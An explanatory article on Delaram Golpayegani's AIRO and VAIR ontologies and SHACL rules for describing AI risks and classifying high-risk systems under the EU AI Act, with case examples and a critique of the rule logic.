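# Delaram Golpayegani's ontologies for AI risk and EU AI Act compliance

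## Who is Delaram Golpayegani, and what problem does her work address?

Delaram Golpayegani is a computer scientist in Dublin who builds machine-readable vocabularies and software for complying with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a law in force since 1 August 2024 that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Her Trinity College Dublin staff page, *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani*, lists a 2025 doctorate in computer science and a research fellowship at the university's ADAPT Centre. Since January 2021 she has served, through the National Standards Authority of Ireland, as an Irish expert on the European and international committees that write AI standards. The authority gave her an award for standards work in 2023. She has also taken part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to her ADAPT Centre profile, *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani*.

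Golpayegani's work addresses the large amount of paperwork involved in complying with the EU AI Act. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications in the EU will have to record what the system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it, then keep that record up to date and show it to authorities and customers. Golpayegani proposes storing this information as structured data, which software can search, check against rules and turn into documents.

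### What the Act requires, and of whom

In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level and face few or no duties. Golpayegani's work concerns high-risk AI systems, the second-highest level, which the Act permits only if they meet requirements such as risk management and documentation.

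An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU product laws, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices, and AI used as a safety component of a product covered by these laws can be high-risk. Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit.

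Classification therefore depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the Act uses to mean the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use. The same text classifier can sort customer emails or job applications, but only the second use appears in Annex III, so a description of the software alone is not enough to determine whether the duties apply.

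Most of those duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider has to:

- work out which class the system belongs to (Article 6);
- run a risk management system throughout the system's life (Article 9);
- compile technical documentation, the file with which it shows that the system complies (Article 11 and Annex IV);
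- give deployers the information they need to use the system properly (Article 13);
- register most Annex III systems in an EU database (Article 49).

The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer obligations, although some deployers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights (Article 27). The provider or an outside body assesses conformity, largely from the documents. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules, and Golpayegani does not cover them.

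### Missing standards and later deadlines

The Act sets out what a provider must achieve but gives much less detail on how. For instance, it requires a risk management system but prescribes no method for estimating how likely a harm is. EU product law has long worked this way. Legislators write the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Lewis, Filip and Pandit explain in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI* that referring to standards lets regulators cope with technical change and rely on an international consensus that includes more than industry.

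The arrangement depends on standards that mostly do not exist yet. The European Parliament's research service records the delays in *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is developing them. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, and the others are still in development. The ten areas in the original request did not include technical documentation, one of Golpayegani's main subjects.

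The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The new timetable is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, apart from those for high-risk systems |
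| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the postponement mainly gives the EU more time. Providers of Annex III systems have about a year before their duties apply, and most of the standards for meeting them are still drafts.

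### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

Golpayegani's tools use the standards of the Semantic Web, a set of technologies for publishing data on the web in a form that software can interpret. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, maintains them. The basic unit is a statement in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. For example:

*exam monitor — has purpose — detecting cheating*

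A knowledge graph is a set of such statements. If the graph also states that an exam monitor has the risk of false accusation and that false accusation affects students, software can follow the links and list every system that carries a risk for students, although no single statement contains that list. Subjects and relations usually have their own web addresses, so two companies that use the same address for "provider" can be sure they mean the same thing, and a third can add statements about it without asking either.

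An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. In the example above, the kinds would be AI systems, purposes and risks, and "has risk" would be a relation that points to a risk. The ontology sets the terms people use to state the facts that the graph holds about a particular system.

### Comparing a law, a checklist and a standard

One early use of these methods was to compare instructions for managing AI responsibly. By 2022 organisations had several sets to choose from, some of which conflicted. *Comparison and analysis of 3 Key AI documents* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022) compares three: the proposed AI Act, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) and the draft of ISO/IEC 42001. ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment checklist from an expert group set up by the European Commission. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard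 for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work.

A law, a checklist and a management standard do not share a vocabulary. Golpayegani and her co-authors therefore used an upper-level ontology, a small set of very general concepts under which the terms of each document can be placed. It came from Lewis and colleagues, who had reduced the subject to three kinds of things:

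- an *entity*, such as a dataset, a policy or a plan;
- an *activity*, something that happens over time and uses or generates entities;
- an *agent*, a person or organisation that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Lewis and colleagues had already broken down the common template for ISO management standards into 17 activities. One of them, "address risks and opportunities", is the organisation's responsibility. It uses a list of stakeholders, their requirements, and the internal and external issues that affect the system to produce an AI risk management plan. Top management is responsible for another, establishing the AI policy. Once the duties in a different document are described in the same form, a reader can look for the counterpart of each activity, and an activity without one may indicate a gap.

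Lewis and colleagues compared activities, rather than the characteristics that dominate public debate, such as fairness and transparency, because many of those characteristics still lacked a settled definition for AI. It is easier to establish whether two documents both call for an internal audit than whether they mean the same thing by "fair". The researchers also had a practical reason for choosing W3C technology. A stricter type of ontology would have needed a central authority to keep everyone's use of the concepts consistent, and legislators, standards committees and companies share no such authority.

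This initial comparison covered documents that were still changing, and its authors published it as a knowledge graph so that others could extend it. In a keynote that October, *Semantic Models in Integrating AI Regulations and Standards*, co-author Dave Lewis (2022) reported that comparing the ISO management structure with the ALTAI checklist "indicates good potential match to ethical requirements". Golpayegani also submitted a mapping between ALTAI and the draft standard to JTC 21 as input to its work.

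Two documents can both require a risk assessment but cover risks to different parties, so a match between their activities is only a potential one. ISO's risk vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and focuses on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives very well while paying little attention to the people its system affects, and a comparison of activities would still show a match.

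This difference became important because many people expected ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) told its clients so in January 2024, and Golpayegani and her colleagues also thought it a strong candidate. It fitted the Act's requirement for a quality management system, and independent bodies could certify organisations against it. Soler and colleagues, researchers at the Commission, judged the international standards insufficient for the Act. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026), they were concerned that ISO/IEC documents address risk from the organisation's perspective and so miss what the Act is meant to protect. The harmonised standard of October 2026 covers quality management, the subject for which ISO/IEC 42001 had seemed the natural choice. Providers are still waiting for a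 harmonised standard on risk management, where the two definitions differ most.

### From activities to single requirements

If matching activities can hide a disagreement, the comparison has to cover the wording too. In *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) compared the wording using another ontology, Trustworthy AI Requirements (TAIR), to find out how far conformity with a standard would amount to compliance with the Act.

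Their method begins by collecting the terms that a document formally defines and every clause that contains "shall" or "shall not", the wording that marks an obligation. They then split each clause into atomic requirements, which cannot usefully be divided further, and link each requirement to the concepts it mentions. The results go into a graph database that anyone can search. They represent the concepts in SKOS, a W3C format that records only whether one concept is broader than, narrower than or otherwise related to another. They chose it because a more rigorous format would have committed them to a precise account of trustworthy AI, and they saw many competing accounts and few worked examples.

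With both texts in this form, a requirement in the Act may have a full match in the standard, a partial match or none. A match is partial if the two texts define a concept differently, or if the Act has "shall" where the standard has only "should" or "may".

Hernandez and colleagues extracted 118 requirements from the provider's obligations in the draft Act. They linked these to 46 concepts that the draft defined, and found 23 further expressions that might need a definition from elsewhere, such as "residual risk", "human oversight" and "logs". The figure of 23 slightly overstates the number of undefined terms, because the list includes "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the draft did define. But it also includes "risk" itself, which the final Act defines.

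These numbers show that the method works on a real legal text and that the draft left important words open to interpretation. They do not include how many of the 118 requirements a standard would satisfy, which a provider would most like to know. For the standards, the mapping used ISO's general template for management systems and its AI terminology, not the finished ISO/IEC 42001. The team checked the ontology with OOPS!, a program that scans for common design errors, and found only minor ones. This tested how the ontology was built, not whether its links are legally accurate. The numbers also apply to the draft Act. A shorter 2024 version by Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*, refers to the chapters of the final Act but repeats all three figures unchanged.

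A close analysis of one article of the EU AI Act suggests that full matches between the Act's requirements and international standards will be uncommon. Article 10, on data governance, breaks down into 22 atomic requirements with 74 undefined terms, and there are few direct counterparts in ISO/IEC 5259, the international standard on data quality for machine learning.

Better definitions would not remove every difficulty. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, but its technical requirements, and probably the standards too, apply to AI of any kind. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser that misunderstands some accents. The acceptable level of error may be quite different for ambulance dispatch and for assessing primary school children, and a general standard is unlikely to specify either level.

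### The case for knowledge graphs

Golpayegani and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that providers have to maintain, search and share a great deal of information while the system, its components and its context keep changing. Golpayegani's argument for using knowledge graphs in compliance starts with this problem. If a supplier replaces a model inside a product, for example, the provider needs to find every risk, test result and safeguard that depended on the old one. Someone would have to read through a set of text documents to find them, but in a knowledge graph a query can find them by following links, provided that someone recorded those links.

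The rules also change. EU institutions published seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, the Omnibus has since amended it, and the Commission can alter the list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. If a compliance tool stores the legal conditions as data, separate from its code, its maintainers can revise a condition without rebuilding the tool, though someone still has to interpret each amendment.

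An AI system may also involve several companies, with one supplying the data, another the model, a third the finished product, and a fourth using it. Lewis counted 19 existing product regulations and 29 new high-risk uses in the draft as it stood in 2022, with authorities in 27 member states to enforce them. Companies may already have an internal scheme, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, that they would like to reuse. Hernandez and colleagues cite an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for demonstrating compliance. They expect that mapping a company's own scheme to a harmonised standard could reduce this cost, but they have not measured any saving.

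Article 71(4) of the Act requires the information in the EU database of high-risk systems to be machine-readable. This is a good argument for structured data but a weaker one for knowledge graphs in particular, because an ordinary spreadsheet is machine-readable in the usual sense. Golpayegani and colleagues use the term more strictly. They describe a well-known collection of 1,725 AI risks from MIT as not machine-readable, although anyone can download it as a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet lacks a shared definition for each column and links to other people's data. Whether a provider needs those depends on how much information it has to exchange with others.

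Of the arguments for this work, openness concerns the public most directly. If the terms and rules are on the web in an open format, a lawyer or a campaign group can inspect the interpretation of the Act built into a tool, object to it and publish a correction. Hernandez and colleagues hope that civil society organisations will use such resources to monitor enforcement. However, ISO and the European standards bodies sell their standards, so copyright limits how much of the text a public graph can reproduce, and TAIR is only partly open to such inspection. Lewis sees this as a question of legitimacy and argues that standards that give effect to fundamental rights should be free to read.

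All of this assumes that the organisations involved use the same terms for the same things. Golpayegani and her colleagues found ontologies that covered parts of the subject, such as bias, explainability or ethical principles, but none that fully covered AI risk. She therefore built AIRO, a small core ontology, and VAIR, a larger vocabulary that supplies the specific values.

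## How do AIRO and VAIR describe an AI system and its risks?

AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, is a small set of general terms for describing an AI system and what could go wrong with it. It has 56 classes (kinds of thing, such as "AI system" or "risk") and 61 relations that can link them. The relation *has risk* joins the half of the ontology that describes the system in use to the half that describes its risks.

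The description of the system covers its domain (such as education), purpose, techniques and components, and the people and organisations involved. A purpose is what someone wants the technology for, such as checking who is driving a taxi, while a capability is what it can do, such as recognising faces. An AI user interacts with the system and an AI subject is affected by it, and the same person can be both.

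The *has risk* relation can link either a component or a whole system to a risk. A provider that buys a model can therefore attach a risk to the model, and a query can find every product that contains that model.

For most terms, Golpayegani and colleagues used the Act's definition if there was one and otherwise looked for one in the ISO standards. Five classes, including "provider" and "deployer", have definitions from the Act. Eight classes, all in the half about risk, have definitions from ISO 31073, the general vocabulary of risk management. Each of these definitions includes a link to its source.

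### The chain from source to impact

AIRO breaks down a risk into a chain of four things:

- a *risk source*, which can give rise to a risk, such as unrepresentative training data;
- the *risk* itself;
- a *consequence*, the direct outcome of the risk;
- an *impact*, the outcome of a consequence for individuals, groups, society or the environment.

Other relations link the impact to the people who suffer it and to the area it concerns, such as physical health or the right to privacy. Users can state a likelihood for anything in the chain, but a severity only for a consequence or an impact.

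In AIRO, a control is a measure that detects, mitigates or eliminates any of the four links in the chain. ISO defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. For example, a company that finds its speech recogniser unreliable for some accents could collect more recordings, which acts on the risk source, or have a person check the transcripts, which acts on the consequence. An auditor who sees only the transcript checks knows that the recogniser is still unreliable for those accents.

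### Three definitions of risk

Risk is the exception to the order of preference, because AIRO does not use the Act's definition. The Act bases its definition on the probability and severity of harm, and ISO bases its own on uncertainty about objectives, but neither mentions AI. AIRO defines risk as "the state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm, expressed in terms of risk sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity.

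This definition takes uncertainty from ISO and the restriction to harm from the Act. In her doctoral thesis, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (2025), Golpayegani explains that she left out the good effects that ISO allows for because the Act does not weigh risks against benefits. She added sources and impacts because likelihood and severity alone do not capture the Act's concern with people's health, safety and rights, and because the Act's rules on data imply that providers should deal with risks at their source. AIRO has no method for combining likelihood and severity into a level of risk, so the provider has to choose one.

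AIRO separates consequence from impact in reply to Soler and colleagues, who objected that ISO's documents describe risk from the organisation's side. If a bank's credit model becomes less accurate, for example, the bank's losses on bad loans are a consequence, and the wrongful refusal of a mortgage is an impact on the applicant. Because the terms are separate, a query can find every risk for which nobody has recorded an impact, as when the bank records only its own losses. AIRO does not require anyone to record an impact, though, and that would take a separate rule.

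The published specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, lists impact as a kind of consequence, which slightly blurs the distinction between the two. Software that follows this hierarchy will also return impacts when it searches for consequences, unless the query excludes them.

### An example: Uber's identity check for drivers

Uber used a facial recognition system, the Real-Time ID Check, to check that only the registered driver was using an account. If it failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost the contract, and their driver and vehicle licences were revoked. It failed for a number of drivers from Black, Asian and minority ethnic (BAME) backgrounds. The case comes from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents involving AI. *AIRO*, the 2022 paper by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis that introduced the ontology, describes it in these terms. The statements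 below use the paper's values, slightly shortened, with AIRO's current relations. The two marked "illustrative" are invented to show how the relations work.

- *ID Check — is applied within domain — employment*
- *ID Check — has purpose — identifying drivers to decide on contract termination*
- *ID Check — has capability — facial recognition*
- *ID Check — has AI subject — BAME drivers*
- *ID Check — has risk — inaccurate identification of BAME drivers*
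- *bias in training — is risk source for — inaccurate identification of BAME drivers*
- *inaccurate identification of BAME drivers — has consequence — failure to identify some drivers*
- *failure to identify some drivers — has impact — unfair dismissal*
- *unfair dismissal — has impact on area — non-discrimination*
- *ID Check — has risk control — manual review*
- *manual review — mitigates — failure to identify some drivers* (illustrative)
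- *unfair dismissal — has severity — high* (illustrative)

Once the case is described this way, software can trace the dismissals back to the algorithm's training, or list this system with every other one that affects non-discrimination. It can also show gaps in the description, such as the severity of the impact, which the researchers found no information about.

The list records only that a control existed, so it includes manual review even though drivers were unfairly dismissed. Golpayegani acknowledges that AIRO and VAIR do not cover activities and processes over a system's life, which a provider has to demonstrate to comply. A provider would need other terms to record who carried out the reviews, when, and with what result.

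### Why there are two vocabularies

AIRO's terms are now too general to describe a case on their own. AIRO includes "purpose", for example, but a specific purpose such as "filtering job applications" has to come from another source. AIRO originally included such specific terms itself. The version that Golpayegani and colleagues published in 2022 was a single ontology of 276 classes, including 76 purposes and 47 risk sources.

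AIRO became harder to manage and reuse as it grew. The EU institutions were still amending the AI Act and ISO was still publishing AI standards, and the researchers noticed that these changes kept adding specific terms but hardly affected the general ones. They therefore kept the general terms in AIRO and moved the specific ones to VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks. An organisation that wants its own list of risks for, say, banking can now build on AIRO without taking on everything in VAIR.

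VAIR has 402 classes, which Golpayegani and colleagues group as follows.

| Group | Classes | Largest lists |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 148 | 118 purposes, 11 domains |
| AI technology | 104 | 32 capabilities, 23 components |
| Risk | 80 | 44 risk sources, 20 controls |
| Documents and standards | 36 | 23 standards, 13 types of document |
| Stakeholders | 34 | 17 types of operator, 17 types of AI subject |

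Purposes dominate VAIR because the Act classifies AI systems largely by purpose. To make the vocabulary more comprehensive, the researchers kept some purposes that legislators had removed from Annex III before the final version. A purpose's inclusion in VAIR therefore doesn't mean that the Act treats it as high-risk.

### Few terms for harm

VAIR has surprisingly few terms for what happens when something goes wrong. The specification by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, lists four consequences and five impacts. The consequences are bias, decreased robustness, decreased security and degraded accuracy. The impacts are overreliance, distortion of human behaviour, physical injury, psychological harm, and "wellbeing impact", which is a heading for the previous three. The impacts do not include unfair dismissal, the harm in the Uber case.

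There are more risk sources, 44 in all, but they are unevenly spread. Of these, 25 concern data, and 15 of those repeat the same five faults (biased, erroneous, incomplete, irrelevant and unrepresentative) for training, validation and test data. The AI model has a single entry with no subentries.

Other projects classify AI risks and harms in much more detail. *The AI risk repository* (2024), MIT's collection of 1,725 risks, draws on 74 frameworks and sorts the effects of the risks into seven areas, from discrimination and privacy violations to weapons development. A closer comparison is a taxonomy of harms based on the AIAAIC repository, which Golpayegani helped develop and which has 9 main categories and 69 subcategories.

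Golpayegani says the lists are short because the Act and the ISO standards, her main sources, contain little about specific AI risks, and because risks depend on the context in which people use a system. She does not consider this much of a limitation, since anyone can add terms in the same open format. AIRO can also describe a harm that has no ready-made name by stating who suffers it and which area it concerns. In the Uber case, it describes the harm largely by its area, "non-discrimination".

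This is a reasonable defence of AIRO, whose general terms fit harms that nobody has listed yet, but a weaker one of VAIR. If two companies each add their own term for unfair dismissal, software will treat the terms as different things until someone links them, which is the problem a shared vocabulary is supposed to avoid. Golpayegani and colleagues accept that an agreed taxonomy would require involving many stakeholders, which they considered impractical for their own project.

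### How the researchers tested the ontologies

The main test used competency questions, which an ontology's terms must be able to answer. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote four sets, about identifying high-risk systems, stating an intended purpose, documenting a system and its risks, and registering it in the EU database. For example, answering "Who is the deployer of the AI system?" requires the class "AI deployer" and the relation "is deployed by". AIRO had the terms for these questions, and VAIR had all the values needed to express the uses in Annex III. The researchers had used the same questions to design the ontologies, so the test checked the ontologies against the researchers' own specification. Golpayegani did not assess whether VAIR was complete for any other purpose.

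Other tests checked technical quality. Two automated reasoners checked the ontologies for logical contradictions. FOOPS!, a program that tests whether an ontology is easy to find, access, combine with others and reuse, gave both ontologies the maximum score. OOPS!, the scanner for common design errors, gave a few warnings. Some were about deliberate choices, such as leaving certain relations open to any kind of subject or object, and one was a false alarm. Golpayegani could not scan the final versions with OOPS! because the service was unavailable in September 2024.

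These programs are poor at detecting terms with the wrong meaning. On the *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)* page, the relation "is used within locality" must point to a hardware platform, when it should point to a place. The page also gives "human involvement" the same web address as "automation level". These are probably copying errors, but they matter because software tells terms apart by their web addresses. A contradiction checker would not flag a place that is also a hardware platform unless the ontology stated that nothing can be both. One of the remaining OOPS! warnings was that AIRO lacks some statements of this kind.

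The researchers also used the ontologies to describe three cases: the Uber system, a fictional exam-monitoring system, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess whether a victim of gender violence is likely to be attacked again. VioGén was the hardest because it involved two chains of risk. In one, poor answers to a questionnaire led to inaccurate predictions, which could leave a victim without protection. In the other, officers could raise the system's score but usually trusted it despite warning signs. AIRO could express both chains, although the available sources gave no cause or control for the second.

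All three cases show that the terms can describe realistic systems in different fields. But the researchers chose well-documented cases and wrote the descriptions themselves, so the cases don't show whether others would use the terms in the same way. Other people might not, since even the people who designed the terms place the same problem at different points in the chain. In the VioGén example, excessive trust in the system is a risk, but VAIR lists overreliance as an impact. In the Uber example, inaccuracy is a risk, but VAIR lists "low accuracy" as a risk source and "degraded accuracy" as a consequence. Two companies could easily differ in the same way, and a search for one version would miss the other. It would be useful to test this by giving the same incident to several people who had no part in the design and comparing their descriptions.

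### From AIRO to the Data Privacy Vocabulary

The most substantial reuse of AIRO and VAIR is in the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which a W3C community group maintains. DPV began as a set of terms for recording how organisations handle personal data, particularly for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Version 2.0, from 2024, extended it to AI and other technologies. Golpayegani proposed more than 150 of its concepts. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the group has since integrated AIRO and VAIR into DPV by consensus.

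This means the vocabularies no longer depend on one research project and have a procedure for agreeing on new terms, which VAIR had lacked. Companies that already describe their data processing with DPV can also describe an AI system that uses the same data without starting a second set of records.

DPV's extension for the AI Act, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Golpayegani, 2026, version of 25 February 2026), covers the Act's definitions in full. It has terms for roles, documents and levels of risk, including "not high-risk", so that a provider can record an assessment that found a system not to be high-risk. It also includes terms for general-purpose AI models, which AIRO and VAIR mostly leave out. It uses the Act's definition of risk instead of AIRO's and treats it as a special case of DPV's broader concept.

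The extension has a class for high-risk systems. The group still plans to add terms for the criteria that make a system high-risk and a full specification for technical documentation, for which it invites contributions. The release predates the Digital Omnibus. It is a community group report, and the W3C has not adopted it as a standard.

### Other uses

The Health AI Risk Taxonomy (HART) is an early test of the claim that others can extend AIRO for their own field. A lawyer, two ethicists of technology and two knowledge engineers used AIRO's structure to organise risks from real healthcare incidents. One of the knowledge engineers was Golpayegani, so HART shows only that the method works when one of AIRO's designers is on the team.

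There is less evidence of use by outsiders. By August 2024, Golpayegani knew of 25 citations of her five main papers by other researchers. She lists ten works that cite the original AIRO paper, and seven of them mention it only as related work or background. One of the ten, Doc-BiasO, is an ontology for documenting bias in machine learning that reuses AIRO's terms. Two students at Trinity also built on AIRO in their degree projects, one of them to record the results of bias tests. The thesis names no companies among those who had reused the ontologies.

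A more prominent possible case is IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. Golpayegani and colleagues write that its machine-readable form, and that of a similar taxonomy from the auditing organisation Eticas, was "inspired by our previous work". They are claiming influence, which is less than adoption. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of tools that connects several well-known risk taxonomies through an ontology. IBM modelled the ontology in LinkML, a language that can generate data in various formats. Companies can add their own risks and map them to existing ones. IBM reports that many of its business customers have used the Atlas to think through the risks of their systems, so there seems to be demand for structured risk data. Such data may reach companies through products like this, with AIRO as one of several influences.

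### Filling VAIR with language models

Keeping VAIR up to date by hand takes a lot of work. Golpayegani notes that several new risk taxonomies, including MIT's, appeared while she was finishing her thesis. She proposes studying whether large language models could help fill and maintain such vocabularies. A tool called ExploreGen already uses a language model to identify the main features of an AI system's use, such as its domain and purpose. She warns that models can produce false information and that people may accept their output too readily, so the method would need quality checks.

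The Artificial Intelligence Ontology, built partly with language models, has 444 concepts, but Golpayegani and colleagues point out that it has no relations to connect them. VAIR could take names for harms from such a list, but the list alone would not show which risk sources lead to those harms or which controls work against them.

Models have improved greatly since Golpayegani proposed this in 2024, and finding candidate terms in incident reports is probably no longer the hard part. People would still have to decide what each term means and where it belongs in the chain. The DPV group already has a process for that, but its members would have to review suggestions as fast as a model can produce them.

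## Can software tell whether an AI system is high-risk?

Software can check a system against Annex III once someone has described the system in the right terms, but most of the legal judgement goes into choosing those terms. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis presented a method for this check in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (2023), when the Act was still a proposal, and Golpayegani later updated it to match the final text. A provider that treats a high-risk system as an ordinary one faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and may have to take the system off the market.

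### Five concepts from 25 categories

Annex III describes 25 categories of high-risk use within its eight areas. Golpayegani annotated each category by hand, marking the features that seemed to make it high-risk. She then grouped similar features and looked for the smallest set that still distinguished the categories. Five concepts remained, all of them in AIRO: domain, purpose, capability, deployer and AI subject.

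This structure is Golpayegani's own and does not appear in the Act. "Purpose" here is only one part of what the Act calls the "intended purpose".

Legislators changed Annex III considerably during the negotiations, so Golpayegani repeated the analysis for five versions of the text, from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final Act of July 2024. She identified the five concepts in the first round and used the other four rounds to check whether they were still enough. She had to change the values but never needed a sixth concept. This is fairly good evidence that the method can still work after future amendments to the list. However, the five texts were versions of one law, and Golpayegani both chose the concepts and judged whether they were enough.

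Other researchers have reused the concepts more often than VAIR, the vocabulary published with them. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 58 works that cite the 2023 paper and found that 14 reused its legal analysis and eight reused VAIR. Several of the 14 came from Nokia Bell Labs, where Bogucka and colleagues were designing a template for AI impact assessment reports. When they assessed the template, they checked the five-concept structure with AI practitioners and compliance experts. Their work supports the concepts as a way to describe a use of AI, but it does not show that rules built on them classify systems correctly.

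Golpayegani and colleagues call the fourth concept "AI user" in their 2026 paper because the draft Act called the deployer a "user". In AIRO, however, the AI user and the deployer are different. For an exam monitor, the AI user would be the instructor and the deployer would be the university.

### An example: police profiling

Point 6(e) of Annex III covers AI that profiles people in criminal investigations. Golpayegani translates it into the five concepts as follows.

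| Concept | Wording or context in the Act | Values that match |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The area "law enforcement" | Law enforcement |
| Purpose | "detection, investigation or prosecution of criminal offences" | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences |
| Capability | "profiling" | Profiling |
| Deployer | Law enforcement authorities, others acting on their behalf, or EU bodies supporting them | A law enforcement authority or its agent, or an EU institution, agency, office or body |
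| AI subject | "natural persons" | Natural person |

A system is high-risk under this rule if it matches all five rows. The rule omits a little of the law's detail. For example, point 6(e) covers EU bodies only when they support law enforcement authorities, but the rule includes any EU body working in the domain of law enforcement.

Golpayegani wrote the rules in SHACL, a language for checking whether a knowledge graph satisfies stated conditions. She chose it over three similar languages because it is an official W3C recommendation. People normally use SHACL to find faults in data, such as a customer record without an address, so a SHACL checker produces a detailed report only when the data fail a condition. If the condition were "this is a police profiling system", the checker would report every system except the police profiling systems the rule is meant to find.

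She therefore wrote each rule as a negation. The rule for point 6(e) requires that a system not combine the five values. A police profiling system fails this condition, so the checker reports a message that cites point 6(e) and summarises its wording. The provider can then look up the clause and decide whether the finding is right.

Golpayegani encoded both the Council's 2022 position and the final Act, so software can check the same description of a system against either set of rules. If the Commission were considering a change to Annex III, it could encode the new wording and see which existing systems would change category, provided it had descriptions of them.

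### Missing values and extra purposes

Golpayegani tested each rule on two invented systems, one that should match and one that should not. Two tests are enough to catch a misspelt term or a missing negation, but they may not catch errors that occur when a description is incomplete or has several values for the same concept. The printed rule for point 6(e) seems to give wrong answers in both situations.

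The cause is a SHACL condition called *sh:class*, which the rule uses for all five concepts. Under the SHACL specification, every recorded value has to belong to the stated class, so the condition is satisfied when there are no values. If a police force has a profiling system and nobody has recorded its purpose, the rule treats the purpose as a match and reports the system as high-risk. It would even report a system as high-risk if none of the five concepts had a recorded value. Golpayegani's pseudocode for the same rule would give the opposite result, because it starts from "not high-risk" and changes the answer only if every concept matches.

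An extra purpose causes the more serious error. The police might use the system both to investigate crimes, which is on the list, and to plan patrols, which is not. The purpose condition then fails, so the five values no longer combine and the checker produces no report. The system would therefore pass as not high-risk, even though one of its purposes makes it high-risk.

Real systems often have more than one purpose. Proctify, a fictional exam monitor devised by Golpayegani and colleagues, has three: detecting prohibited behaviour during a test, analysing facial behaviour and analysing video. Only the first corresponds to a category in Annex III. If the rule for exam monitoring has the same form as the one for point 6(e), it would not flag Proctify as high-risk unless the data also classed the other two purposes as ways of detecting prohibited behaviour.

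These findings come from checking the printed rule against the SHACL specification, and the files that Golpayegani has published on GitHub may behave differently. Both errors are easy to fix, because SHACL can require at least one matching value for a concept and ignore any others. An example rule in *AICat* (2025), the same research group's vocabulary for cataloguing AI systems, uses a simpler condition that requires every system to have at least one provider. This kind of condition would deal with missing values but not with extra purposes.

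### What the user has to decide

Golpayegani also built a free web tool, ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, for people who do not write SHACL. The user chooses values for the five concepts from lists taken from VAIR. The tool turns the answers into a small knowledge graph, runs the rules and returns "high-risk" or "not high-risk" with a report. A user who gives one value for each concept avoids both problems above. The tool's page describes the result as guidance, not legal advice.

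Golpayegani acknowledges that the result depends on the values the user chooses. For example, Golpayegani and colleagues consider Uber's identity check for drivers high-risk under point 4(b), which covers decisions affecting the terms of working relationships, such as ending a driver's contract. If Uber had given the purpose only as "verifying drivers' identity", which is also true, the rule for point 4(b) would not have matched.

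Other choices depend on a legal question that the user may not notice. VioGén, the Spanish police system, is probably high-risk under point 6(a), which covers assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. It could also fall under point 5(a), on eligibility for essential public assistance, but only if police protection counts as such assistance. Someone who selects that purpose from a list has assumed that it does. An expert could still review this assumption more easily than in a long report, because the five values are stated separately.

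### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system can match a category in Annex III and still not be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the example of a system that does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. The system also has to meet one of four conditions:

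- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment covered by Annex III.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, so it makes no difference to point 6(e). It could matter a great deal in recruitment, where a program that only puts job applications into a standard layout before a person reads them might well qualify. A program that ranks the applicants would not qualify if the ranking involved profiling.

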